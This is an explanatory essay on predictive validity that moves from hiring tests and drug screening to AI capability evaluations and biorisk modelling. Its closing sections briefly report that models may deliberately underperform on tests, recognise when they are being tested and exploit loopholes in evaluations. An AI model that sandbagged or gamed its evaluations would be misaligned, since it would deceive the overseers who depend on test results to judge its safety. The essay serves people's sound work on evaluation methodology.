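The correlation across all eight drivers is 0.76. If the company had hired only the four highest scorers, the correlation among them would have been zero. The company might then have dropped the test as useless, even though the test had picked out the four best drivers.

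During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces measured how much selecting people by test score lowers the test's measured correlation with success. It sent just over 1,000 men to pilot training regardless of their scores. Robert Thorndike reported in *Personnel Selection* (1949) that the combined test score correlated 0.64 with success in training across the whole group, but only 0.18 among the 136 men who would have qualified under the normal rules.

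Most employers can't afford such an experiment, so psychologists estimate what the correlation would have been among all applicants:

r_all = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. If a test correlates 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and a company hires only the top-scoring tenth, it will see a correlation of about 0.23. The formula turns 0.23 back into 0.5, which is correct only if the relationship between scores and performance is the same below the pass mark as above it. The company can't check this without hiring some people who scored below the mark.

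### The revision of 2022

Psychologists have used corrections like this to combine many studies into a single estimate for each kind of test. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier reviews often corrected too much. Many of the original studies were concurrent, meaning that companies tested people they already employed. The companies had not used the test to hire these employees, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' would have. Reviewers still applied the same correction to these studies as to studies of people hired for their high scores.

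For example, suppose a study of current employees finds a correlation of 0.25, and the employees' scores vary as much as applicants' scores do. The right estimate is then 0.25, but a reviewer who wrongly assumes that hiring has cut the standard deviation of scores by a third will raise it to 0.36.

The table compares some of the revised estimates with those in a widely cited 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers by fixed rules.

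| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Sackett and colleagues conclude that these methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. According to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, structured interviews may now be the best predictor, replacing cognitive ability tests, which psychologists had long ranked first.

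Critics reply that most of the new estimates are just the old ones without the correction. Dropping the correction is right only if most of the original studies were concurrent. Critics also object that the revision depended on too many subjective decisions. When a study doesn't record how the company hired its staff, neither side can be sure how much to correct its result. But a reviewer who adds a large correction needs some evidence that range restriction occurred, and for many of these studies there was little.

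### What a correlation is worth

A correlation of 0.3 sounds low. Squaring it shows that the test accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in performance. In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell proposed a more useful way to judge a test, which is to work out how many of the people it selects will be suitable. The answer depends on the correlation, the share of applicants who are suitable and the share the employer hires:

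share of hires who are suitable = P(score above the cut-off and suitable) / P(score above the cut-off)

Suppose half of the bus company's 1,000 applicants would make suitable drivers, and it hires the 100 with the highest scores. If scores and performance jointly follow a bell curve, the results are:

| Correlation | Suitable drivers among 100 hired |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 84 |

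So a test with a correlation of 0.3 gives the company 21 more suitable drivers than choosing at random, which could easily be worth the cost of testing. The 2022 revision lowered the estimate for cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. That is nearly the same as moving from the bottom row of the table to the middle one, which means about 13 fewer suitable people in every 100 hired.

A test with the same correlation of 0.5 helps much less if the company has to hire 900 of the 1,000 applicants. It then raises the share of suitable drivers only from 50 to 54 percent. No single correlation can therefore serve as the minimum for every test.

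This calculation also leaves out the rejected applicants. With a correlation of 0.3, the company hires 29 unsuitable drivers and turns away 429 suitable applicants. There are only 100 jobs, so even a perfect test would turn away 400 suitable applicants, but the other 29 miss out because the test is weak. The company pays for the unsuitable drivers it hires, but it never finds out which rejected applicants it should have hired.

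### What a second test adds

Taylor and Russell compared a test with choosing at random, but a company usually has some other information about its applicants. What matters to it is then the test's incremental validity over that information. If two methods correlate r₁ and r₂ with performance and r₁₂ with each other, the best weighted combination of them has a correlation R with performance, where:

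R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose the bus company already uses a structured interview that correlates 0.42 with job performance and is considering a cognitive ability test that correlates 0.31. If interview and test scores are uncorrelated, using both raises the correlation with performance to 0.52. If they correlate 0.6 with each other, using both raises it only to 0.43, because the test mostly duplicates information from the interview. The test predicts performance equally well in both cases, so the company can't use a study of the test alone to decide whether to buy it.

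### When there is no good criterion

A company that hires three drivers a year will never have enough data for a meaningful correlation between test scores and job performance. Other companies have plenty of employees but no good way to measure how well they perform. Psychologists have proposed several ways to justify a test in such cases, and they disagree about what "valid" should mean.

Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validity for situations where nobody accepts any single criterion as adequate. If a video test measures hazard perception, for example, experienced drivers should do better than learners, training should raise scores, and scores should have little to do with eyesight once drivers can see the screen clearly. Researchers can test all these predictions without waiting for crashes.

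When such a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl say that the test may not measure the attribute, the investigator's theory of the attribute may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. This is another instance of Duhem's problem. An investigator who likes the test can always blame the theory, so a construct argument is easier to defend against contrary evidence than a claim that the test correlates with crashes.

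Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that construct validity includes the other kinds of validity, because all evidence about a test, including its content and its correlation with later outcomes, helps to show what the scores mean and whether people should act on them. He identified two main ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the attribute it is meant to measure, as a driving hazard test with no night-time clips would. It can also measure something irrelevant, such as reading ability if the hazard test's instructions were in difficult English.

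Messick also counted some of a test's social consequences as evidence about its validity. If a bus company's test of how well applicants see hazards excludes many immigrants because its English is difficult, the test is flawed. He would not call the test invalid if it excluded people only because they are worse at seeing hazards, although the company might still have other reasons to change how it hires.

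Treating validity as a single concept encourages testers to look at all the evidence, but it doesn't give them a standard for how much is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues, who apply these ideas to AI, keep the kinds of validity separate because a narrow claim may need only one or two of them. People can then draw modest conclusions from a test that would not support a broader claim.

Michael Kane's approach is more practical. He treats validation as an argument for one stated interpretation or use of the scores, and requires testers to set out each step. The bus company's argument might be:

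1. The score accurately records how the applicant responded to these video clips.
2. The applicant would respond similarly to other clips.
3. People who respond well to clips also respond well on the road.
4. Hiring people with high scores will therefore reduce crashes.

Each step needs its own evidence. Retesting applicants with new clips would support step 2 but not step 3, for which the bus company needs data from real driving. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) summarises the procedure as stating the conclusion, listing the conditions under which it follows, collecting evidence for and against them, then narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. Without evidence for step 3, the company could still use the test to decide which new drivers need extra training with clips, but it shouldn't claim that the test prevents crashes.

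Denny Borsboom and his colleagues argued in 2004 that psychologists had made validity far too complicated. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation is not enough. For example, children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability. In 2013 Borsboom and Keith Markus objected to Kane's view that validity depends on how well the evidence supports an interpretation, because a false interpretation could then be highly valid.

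Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two accounts are compatible, because Borsboom explains what validity is and Kane explains how to find out whether a test has it. This seems right for claims about measurement. But an employer may need only a forecast, as with Cronbach and Meehl's block-stacking test. A company can reasonably use a questionnaire about commuting distance and past jobs if it predicts well who will leave within a year, even if it measures no single attribute and so isn't valid by Borsboom's definition. Conversely, a perfect measure of hazard perception would be of little use to a company if tired drivers caused most of its crashes.

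The choice between these definitions therefore has little effect on the predictive requirement, because all of them require the company to complete step 3 if it wants to claim fewer crashes. They differ on whether a test that fails step 3 should still be called "valid", even though the company should stop using it.

### What American employers may do instead

US law sets out what an employer must show when it can't run a predictive study. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted common rules in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The rules require evidence of validity only if a hiring method has "adverse impact", which usually means it selects members of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women pass a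 test, the ratio is 0.7, so the employer has to provide evidence that the test is valid.

The usual justification is a study relating scores to job performance. The guidelines normally expect the relationship to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but they set no minimum correlation, for much the same reason as in the bus company example. A test with a low correlation and a large adverse impact gets closer scrutiny. A study is "technically feasible" only if the employer has enough people, a fair measure of their performance and a wide enough range of scores to avoid range restriction. Employers don't have to hire extra people to make a study possible.

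If a study isn't feasible, an employer has several options:

- It can show that the test is a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for typists. It can't defend a test of intelligence, personality or leadership mainly in this way, or a test of skills that people will learn on the job.
- It can borrow a study from another employer if the two jobs involve substantially the same work and nothing else is likely to change the result much. The study should normally also have checked whether the test is fair to different groups.
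- It can argue from construct validity, but the guidelines still expect a study of job performance to have been done somewhere.
- It can keep using a test temporarily if it already has substantial evidence and is running a study to get the rest. If the study then fails, the temporary permission is no defence in court.

An employer with none of these must change the test to remove the adverse impact or find another justification in federal law. The EEOC rules out relying on a test's reputation, name or popularity, or on testimonials from its sellers.

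These rules are close to the purpose-relative version of the predictive requirement. An employer can justify a typing test by its content, because typing is the job, but needs evidence about job performance when inferring a mental trait from a score and good work from that trait. The rules are also stricter when a mistake would harm a particular group, and an employer whose test has no adverse impact can use it without any evidence that it works.

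The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC sent a rule withdrawing their main provisions for White House review on 16 October 2026. It planned to finish in November, and the change would take effect in January 2027. The federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own regulations in July, and the Labor Department published a rule ending its version on 26 October.

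The law behind the guidelines has not changed. An employer whose test has a disparate impact must still show that the test is "job-related" and "consistent with business necessity", and rejected applicants can still sue. According to the National Law Review, courts may continue to find the guidelines' validation principles persuasive. However, a Justice Department opinion from June 2026 treats common methods such as aptitude tests as presumptively job-related. That reverses the guidelines' rule that nobody should assume a test is valid, and it leaves rejected applicants to find evidence that employers could collect much more easily.

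### Screening drugs

Drug companies have a similar selection problem, except that suitable candidates are much rarer. They test huge numbers of compounds on isolated proteins, cells and animals, then try a few of the most promising in people. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists and biologists became able to make and test compounds far faster.

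Their model is essentially Taylor and Russell's calculation. Each compound has a score in a screening test and a true value in patients, and the correlation between the two is the test's predictive validity. The company develops only compounds that score above a threshold. If it can test more compounds, it can set a higher threshold and still have something to develop. The results below come from applying their formula to a case where one compound in 100 would succeed in patients:

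| Correlation with results in patients | Compounds tested for each one chosen | Chosen compounds that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 100,000 | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 8.5% |

In this example, raising the correlation by 0.1 helps more than testing a hundred times as many compounds. When a test is only weakly related to what happens in patients, the highest scorers are mostly compounds that happen to suit the test, and testing more compounds finds ones that suit it even better. The advantage isn't always this large, and testing more compounds helps much more when the correlation is already high.

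Companies use several tests in a row, and when the tests are weak, they have to screen many more compounds to find one that succeeds. Scannell and Bosley consider tests that each pass the top tenth of the starting compounds, where one compound in ten would succeed. A company using four such tests has to screen 22 compounds for each success if every test correlates 0.9 with the others and with the final outcome, but about 739 if the correlations are all 0.3. The share of chosen compounds that fail rises from 9 percent to 52 percent. Adding a test can make the choices worse if it largely repeats an earlier test and poorly predicts results in patients.

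A company can easily miss this, because it normally judges each stage by the next one. A cell test looks successful if the compounds it picks do well in mice, even if neither result is closely related to how they do in people. Repeating the cell test makes its results more consistent but no better at predicting what happens in patients.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the drug industry's average screening test has become less valid over time. Once a good test has led to good drugs for a disease, there is less reason to keep working on that disease, so researchers are left with the diseases for which they have only poor tests. This hypothesis would explain why costs have risen despite better technology. Their model shows that a small fall in validity could cancel out large gains in speed, but it doesn't show that validity fell. Its main results also assume that scores follow a bell curve.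 Other distributions often gave similar results, but not always.

A difference of 0.1 is also very hard to measure. Suppose a company has 100 drugs with results in both mice and people, and the correlation is 0.3. The standard error is about 0.09, so the company couldn't confidently tell this test from one with a correlation of 0.2. Few diseases have close to 100 drugs to compare. The drugs that reached people had also mostly done well in mice, so range restriction makes the estimate worse.

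*Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* points out that when a disease has only a few weakly effective drugs, researchers can hardly use them to test whether an animal model predicts what works. Relying too heavily on predictive validity may also favour models that detect drugs like the existing ones and miss new kinds of treatment. A strict requirement for predictive validity would therefore stop research on the diseases that most need it.

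That objection is convincing for screening, because a company that picks a compound from a screen is only deciding what to work on next (pursuit, in Laudan's terms), and trials in patients will follow. A poor screening test wastes money and leaves good drugs undiscovered, but it doesn't by itself put a harmful drug on the market. The risk is much greater when a doctor or regulator treats a substitute measurement as proof that a drug helps.

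### Drugs that worked on the wrong measure

Many people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, and doctors knew in the 1980s that these patients were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives. Some thought it would be unethical to withhold the drugs from patients in a trial.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, known as CAST, tested this expectation. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs to check that their extra beats stopped, then randomly assigned those who responded to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Debra Echt and her colleagues reported the results in 1991, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial:

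| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3 percent of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5 percent on placebo, which is roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in all of these patients before the main trial began.

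In CAST, the extra beats were a **surrogate endpoint**, a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about. The beats predicted death among patients who weren't taking the drugs, but that didn't show that suppressing the beats with drugs would prevent death, because the drugs also affected the heart in other ways and could cause fatal rhythms. Lucas had similarly argued that an economic relationship that forecasts well can break down once a government tries to exploit it.

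A high correlation between a surrogate and an outcome is not enough to show that a drug that improves the surrogate will also improve the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a good surrogate must capture a treatment's whole effect on the outcome. A surrogate fails this test if the drug also harms patients in a way the surrogate doesn't reflect. Researchers can rarely prove that a surrogate meets this standard for a new drug. The best evidence is usually a series of earlier trials in which treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome, but this evidence is weaker if the new drug works in a different way.

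### Approval first and confirmation later

Regulators still accept surrogates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely approves drugs on evidence that they lower blood pressure, because many trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious diseases. Under this route, a company can use a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, but it normally has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. If that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

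In 2008 the FDA used this route to approve bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer. In the main trial, adding it to chemotherapy had roughly doubled the typical time before the cancer grew or the patient died, from 5.9 months to 11.8, but patients did not live significantly longer. Later trials found a smaller delay and again no clear gain in survival, and the FDA withdrew approval for breast cancer in 2011.

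Confirmation can take much longer. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection intended to prevent premature birth. In an earlier trial, 36 percent of women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo. The FDA treated the reduction in early births as a surrogate for healthier babies. The confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, found almost no difference. In that trial, 11.0 percent of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo. Makena stayed on the market until 2023.

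The larger trial of Makena didn't confirm the drug's effect on premature births, the surrogate used to approve it, so the use of a surrogate wasn't the main problem. A rule against surrogates or a rule requiring a second trial before approval would have kept Makena off the market. Either rule would also have delayed drugs that turned out to work, including some for HIV, when patients had few alternatives and many would have died waiting.

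Accelerated approval is easiest to defend when the disease is serious, no good treatment exists and the confirmatory trial will finish soon. The trial is more likely to finish soon if it starts before approval, because once the drug is on sale, the company has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales, and patients have little reason to join a trial in which they may get a placebo. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. The EEOC had set nearly the same condition in 1978 for employers who wanted to keep using a hiring test before they had finished validating it.

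## What an AI evaluation claims and what it would have to predict

A regulator who approves a drug because it lowers blood pressure knows that lower blood pressure stands for fewer strokes. AI evaluations are often less clear, because people use the same score to support very different claims. GPQA, for example, contains 448 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87 percent correctly, and presented this as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Reuel's *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* points out that one reader might conclude from the score that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high school homework. The claim about homework needs much less evidence than the claim about research papers.

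### Four kinds of claim

People mostly use AI evaluations to support the four kinds of claim below, where X is some task or behaviour.

| Claim | What would check it | Error that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot do X | Whether anyone gets it to do X, using no more time, money and skill than the claim allows for | Missing an ability it has |
| The system can do X | Whether it succeeds at new examples of X under the stated conditions | Crediting it with an ability it lacks |
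| The system is better at X than another system | Which one does X better in real work, when people put equal effort into both | Putting them in the wrong order |
| The system will do X at a given rate | How often it does X in actual use | Underestimating the rate, if X is harmful |

A developer that wants to release a system without special safeguards usually relies on a claim that the system can't do something dangerous. Testers can refute this claim by getting the system to do the dangerous thing once, but they can't prove it by failing repeatedly, because the next person may try a better method.

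A claim that a system can do something is easier to establish, provided its successes are real. They may not be if the system saw the answers during training or the grading was faulty. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model is capable of something if it would reliably succeed at it if it tried. By this definition, a refusal is not evidence that the model is incapable.

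How reliable the system has to be depends on who is using it. A customer wants an assistant that works nearly every time, but someone trying to break into a computer network may be satisfied with a system that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked, 50 attempts give a 92 percent chance of at least one success.

A benchmark can rank models correctly even when their scores don't carry over to new data. In an example Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark in which models label photographs, using new photographs collected in the same way. Models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, but their order stayed the same. The original benchmark therefore predicted which models would do better on the new photographs but overestimated how often they would be right. Rankings of closely matched models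 are less dependable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, redrawing the sample of families used for scoring changed which model best predicted school grades more than half the time.

A claim about a rate is a forecast in the ordinary sense. If a developer claims that its system gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, the test conversations have to resemble the ones people will have. Rate claims are usually about propensity, while the other three kinds are usually about capability.

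### Why capability tests aim at an upper limit

Suppose a bus company fits its buses with a device that stops them going faster than 60 miles an hour. The claim that a bus can't go faster than 60 isn't a prediction about its average speed in city traffic, which might be 12. A lack of correlation between top speeds and average speeds wouldn't count against the claim, but one of these buses travelling at 70 would refute it.

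Likewise, a claim that an AI system can't do something can be right without forecasting what the average user will get from the system. But it does predict that nobody with the stated resources will get the system to do that thing, which is a risky prediction in Popper's sense. Asking for a correlation between scores and harm may also be pointless. If developers release only systems that score low on a dangerous-capability test, range restriction will hide any relationship.

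Testers who want to support such a claim have to look for the system's best performance, because some users will do the same after release. Without building a new system, testers can improve performance by writing clearer instructions, including worked examples, or letting the system reason for longer before it answers. They can also put it in a **scaffold**, software that lets it run programs, search for information, keep notes and correct its mistakes. Another option is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning can add skill and remove the system's tendency to refuse.

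The choice of scaffold alone can make a large difference. CORE-Bench tests whether a system can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI systems on such tests, gives the following results for its hardest level on the pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*:

| Model | Scaffold | Score | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
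| Claude Opus 4.5 | General-purpose scaffold | 33% | $127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42% | $169 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 78% | $87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Code | 47% | $66 |

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the leaderboard's team had published results with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Within about a week, an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, told the team that Claude Code did far better. The team spent three days checking his results. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, the improvement was especially large after the team corrected a few grading errors by hand, and they declared the benchmark solved.

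Within days of the first results, a better scaffold showed that Opus 4.5 could do most of these tasks, so it would have been wrong to conclude from those results that it couldn't. The better scaffold cost about half as much to run, so a bigger budget would not have fixed the first score. The choice of scaffold can also rank models in the wrong order. Sonnet 4 came out six months before Opus 4.5, yet it scored higher with Claude Code than Opus 4.5 did with CORE-Agent.

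A low score can also result from refusals. *AI and biological risk* describes an exercise in which OpenAI had testers try to get GPT-5 to help plan violent attacks. The exercise appeared to test the model's safety training instead of its capabilities. Refusals are evidence of how the model behaves with its safety training in place, but they don't show what someone could get from it after removing that training.

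Readers often can't tell how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, checked whether studies disclosed details such as the scaffold, the tools and how long the model could reason. Full disclosure doesn't guarantee a good test, because the instructions given to the model can be poor even when they are reported accurately.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to use fine-tuning, scaffolds and tools, and to scale its effort to the resources of likely attackers. The review scores this promise at 75 percent and asks for more detail on what those resources are and how much computing power the developer would use for fine-tuning. A claim that a system cannot do something needs a stated limit on the attacker's effort. Otherwise, if the system later does something dangerous, the developer can always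 reply that the attacker tried unusually hard.

### From a biology score to an epidemic

Suppose testers ask an AI system 200 questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory, and it answers 80 percent correctly, more than most experts do. Someone worried about bioterrorism might reason as follows:

1. The system scored 80 percent on these questions.
2. It can therefore help with this kind of laboratory work.
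3. A person using it is therefore more likely to succeed in the laboratory.
4. An epidemic is therefore more likely.

Moving from step 1 to step 2 assumes that the questions represent the work and that the system didn't memorise the answers. Drawing the opposite conclusion from a low score would assume that the testers had drawn out the system's best performance. Some tests no longer help with this step because models do so well on them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that models score close to the maximum on a set of long-form questions about the earliest stage, forming an idea for an attack. It also describes a result in which Anthropic's Mythos model did better than three-quarters of human experts, which Anthropic treated as a necessary but not sufficient sign of a dangerous capability.

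Moving from step 2 to step 3 assumes that correct answers on a screen lead to success in the lab. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) warns that tacit knowledge makes this hard to measure. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing and can't easily put into words, such as how healthy cells should look. A user also has to ask the right questions and notice when an answer is wrong.

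The most direct evidence comes from **uplift trials**, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system, or with two different systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. Fewer of the Beam group's plans scored above zero, and the group's top score was lower.

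However, one participant using Kimi scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's combined total. If that person had been assigned to Beam and done equally well, Beam would have had the higher top score. The trial also involved no laboratory work, so it tests only part of step 3. Beam's developer treats the trial as one piece of evidence, not as a measure of what the model could do in the real world.

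Larger trials can take months, and new models arrive much faster than that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes estimating uplift from benchmark scores:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the uplift that a trial would find, B₁ to Bₙ are the model's scores on n benchmarks, and the β values are weights that researchers estimate from earlier models. Developers would then run human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. This would test the benchmarks' predictive validity, with the trial result as the criterion. But each trial provides only one data point. With five benchmarks and five trials, researchers could usually find weights that fit all five trials perfectly and still forecast the sixth badly, as the cubic curve did with the seedling.

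The last step assumes that some of the people who could now succeed would also try, avoid being caught and start an outbreak that spreads. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates how likely this is for people acting alone or in very small groups. His model combines six quantities: the number of people of each type, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, how often they would be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and the number of people who would die.

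He considers an AI system that raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1 percent to 11 percent, and that also helps people plan attacks. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 percent (90 percent range, 0.02 to 1.4 percent) to about 1 percent (0.15 to 13 percent). Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

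Even in this scenario, there is about a 99 percent chance that no such epidemic happens in a given year, mainly because very few people want to cause one. Righetti starts by assuming that among a million graduates able to make the virus, one would try about every 33 years. He doubles that rate in the scenario with AI help, so part of the increased risk comes from an assumption about how many people would try, and no test of the AI system can check that assumption.

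A high score therefore does not necessarily mean that harm will follow, but a developer can still have good reason to act on it. Righetti assumes that an epidemic could kill 2.5 million people, so expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. Waiting to see whether he is right would teach very little, because even if the yearly risk were 1 percent, about 90 percent of decades would pass without an epidemic.

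His model is useful mainly because it shows which number each piece of evidence affects. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) requires a benchmark's tasks to be demonstrably relevant to a quantity in the risk model. The virology questions could help estimate how many people would succeed in the laboratory, but not how many would be caught.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

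Two recent frameworks set out what someone has to show before drawing a conclusion from an AI evaluation. Salaudeen and colleagues start by asking whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a set of problems, or about a construct, such as reasoning. They also ask whether the testers measured the thing the claim is about and, if not, whether the result supports the claim directly or only through a construct.

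Salaudeen and colleagues apply these questions to GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test in three sciences. If testers claim only that a system can answer questions of this kind, they have measured the right thing and mainly need to show that the test covers those sciences and that the result holds for other questions. If they claim that the system can answer scientific questions in general, they also need evidence that GPQA scores predict this. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence of predictive validity in the paper that introduced GPQA, because nobody had compared its scores with later performance on specialised assessments.

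A claim about general reasoning needs the most support. Testers would have to show that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning and don't just reflect memorised facts. They would also need what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, an account of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to observable results. Salaudeen and colleagues say such accounts mostly don't exist for AI.

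When a decision depends on the claim, they recommend first setting an acceptable level of risk, asking for stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater, and publishing the reasons for the decision. This is close to the purpose-relative version of the predictive requirement. But they describe their ratings of the evidence as subjective, so two careful reviewers could use the framework and disagree about whether to release a system. Their GPQA examples are also all claims that a system can do something, and a claim that it can't would need evidence about how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed.

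Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the reasoning into smaller inferences and list conditions for each. The measured scores (M) and the extra assumptions (A) must together imply the conclusion (I). These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones may sometimes be enough.

| Inference | From | To | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | These test items | New items of the same kind | The model is independent of the test items, which are a large enough random sample |
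| Extrapolation | This test | Other relevant tests | Results hold on related problems, and one way of scoring is informative about others |
| Conceptualization | A group of tests | The task itself | The tests capture the essential parts of the task, and the scoring reflects success at it |
| Predictability | The best result so far | The best possible result | The models are varied, the data are plentiful, and nobody has left out relevant information |
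| Decision | Performance on the task | An action | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

In the virology example, the first three inferences lead from the score to the capability, and the decision inference leads from the capability to a choice about release. Righetti's estimates would help with the first condition of the decision inference. For abstract capabilities, Freiesleben and Zezulka add that researchers need a theory of the capability and test items that the theory connects to it. In their view, it is still unclear how language models "think", so tests designed for people may measure something different in a model.

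Claiming that an AI system can't do something is like claiming that an outcome can't be predicted, because both infer a limit on what is possible from the failure of everyone who has tried. All 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge failed to predict life outcomes well, but Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that even this doesn't show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. One team evaluating an AI system for a few weeks before its release searches much less thoroughly, so its failure to find a capability is weaker evidence that the system lacks it.

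### Assumptions behind a claim of safety

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examine the reasoning that developers use when they clear a system because it failed tests of dangerous capabilities. Testers can't ask it to carry out a real attack, so they use safer proxy tasks. If the system can't do these, developers infer that it is probably safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind this inference:

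1. The testers have considered every relevant way in which the system could cause harm.
2. A system that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task either.
3. The testers have drawn out the system's full capabilities.

Under the second assumption, a model can be dangerous only if it succeeds at the proxy task. A test can satisfy this assumption without predicting harm, just as failing an eye test can rule someone out as a pilot although most people who pass never fly a plane. But if a model could do the dangerous task another way, failing the proxy task is little evidence that it is safe.

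Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse. Experts can work out what human attackers would try. Testers can also have more access than the public. For example, they can fine-tune a version that has had no safety training, while outsiders can use only a monitored online service. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because outsiders can then fine-tune it too. The assumptions are harder to justify when the danger is a system acting on its own. It might find methods that no human has thought of, or deliberately do badly on the tests.

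Developers also use evaluations to forecast whether future models will be dangerous. They look for "precursor" capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions here:

- The developer has considered the threats that the next models could pose.
- The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities well.
- Dangerous capabilities can't appear without the precursors.
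- The testers draw out the precursors fully.
- The precursors appear early enough for the developer to stop in time.
- The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable.
- The resulting forecasts are accurate.

They wrote in 2024 that nobody had a track record of accurate forecasts of this kind, and that there might be few generations of models in which to build one. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. The case for publishing is strong, because a reader can't judge a claim of inability without knowing what it assumes. The case for halting also depends on how bad the harm could be and what would be lost by delaying.

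Some of the assumptions have become harder to justify since then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer can therefore be less confident that its testers have seen a model's full capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

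Disclosure has improved somewhat. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few governments have started to require such practices by law, though most remain voluntary. A framework describes how a company plans to manage risks, which falls short of the reviewed justification Barnett and Thiergart asked for.

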